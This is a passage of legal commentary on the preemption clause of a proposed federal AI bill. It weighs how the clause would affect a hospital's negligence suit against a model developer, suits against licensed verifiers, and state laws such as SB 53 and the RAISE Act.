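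The bill is least clear about lawsuits against developers. Section 9(b) preempts any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new obligations concerning the three subjects. After *Durnell*, a developer could argue that "other requirement" includes a jury's finding. If the hospital also claimed that the developer should have warned the public about the model's hacking ability, the developer would have a plausible defense, because disclosing a model's capabilities is one of the three subjects when it relates to catastrophic risk. The hospital would answer that negligence is a generally applicable law, which section 9(c) preserves.

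The drafters took much more care over suits against the licensed verifiers. Under the bill, a court hearing a willful misconduct claim against a verifier applies the substantive law of the state where the misconduct occurred, unless federal law displaces it. The bill also says that a verifier that followed its federal obligations did not commit willful misconduct. Congress could settle the dispute in *Abdullah* with two similar sentences about developers, one stating whose standard of care applies and the other stating what compliance with federal obligations proves.

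The July text would probably preempt state requirements for approval before release, state audits of catastrophic risk, and most of the disclosure and incident requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could use the word "new" to argue against that result. State purchasing rules would survive because section 9(c) expressly protects them.

The hospital's main claim would probably survive too, because an account monitor is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. One death and $40 million in losses are far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. The developer could still ask for a federal standard of care, but the bill contains no general rule that a court could use as one.
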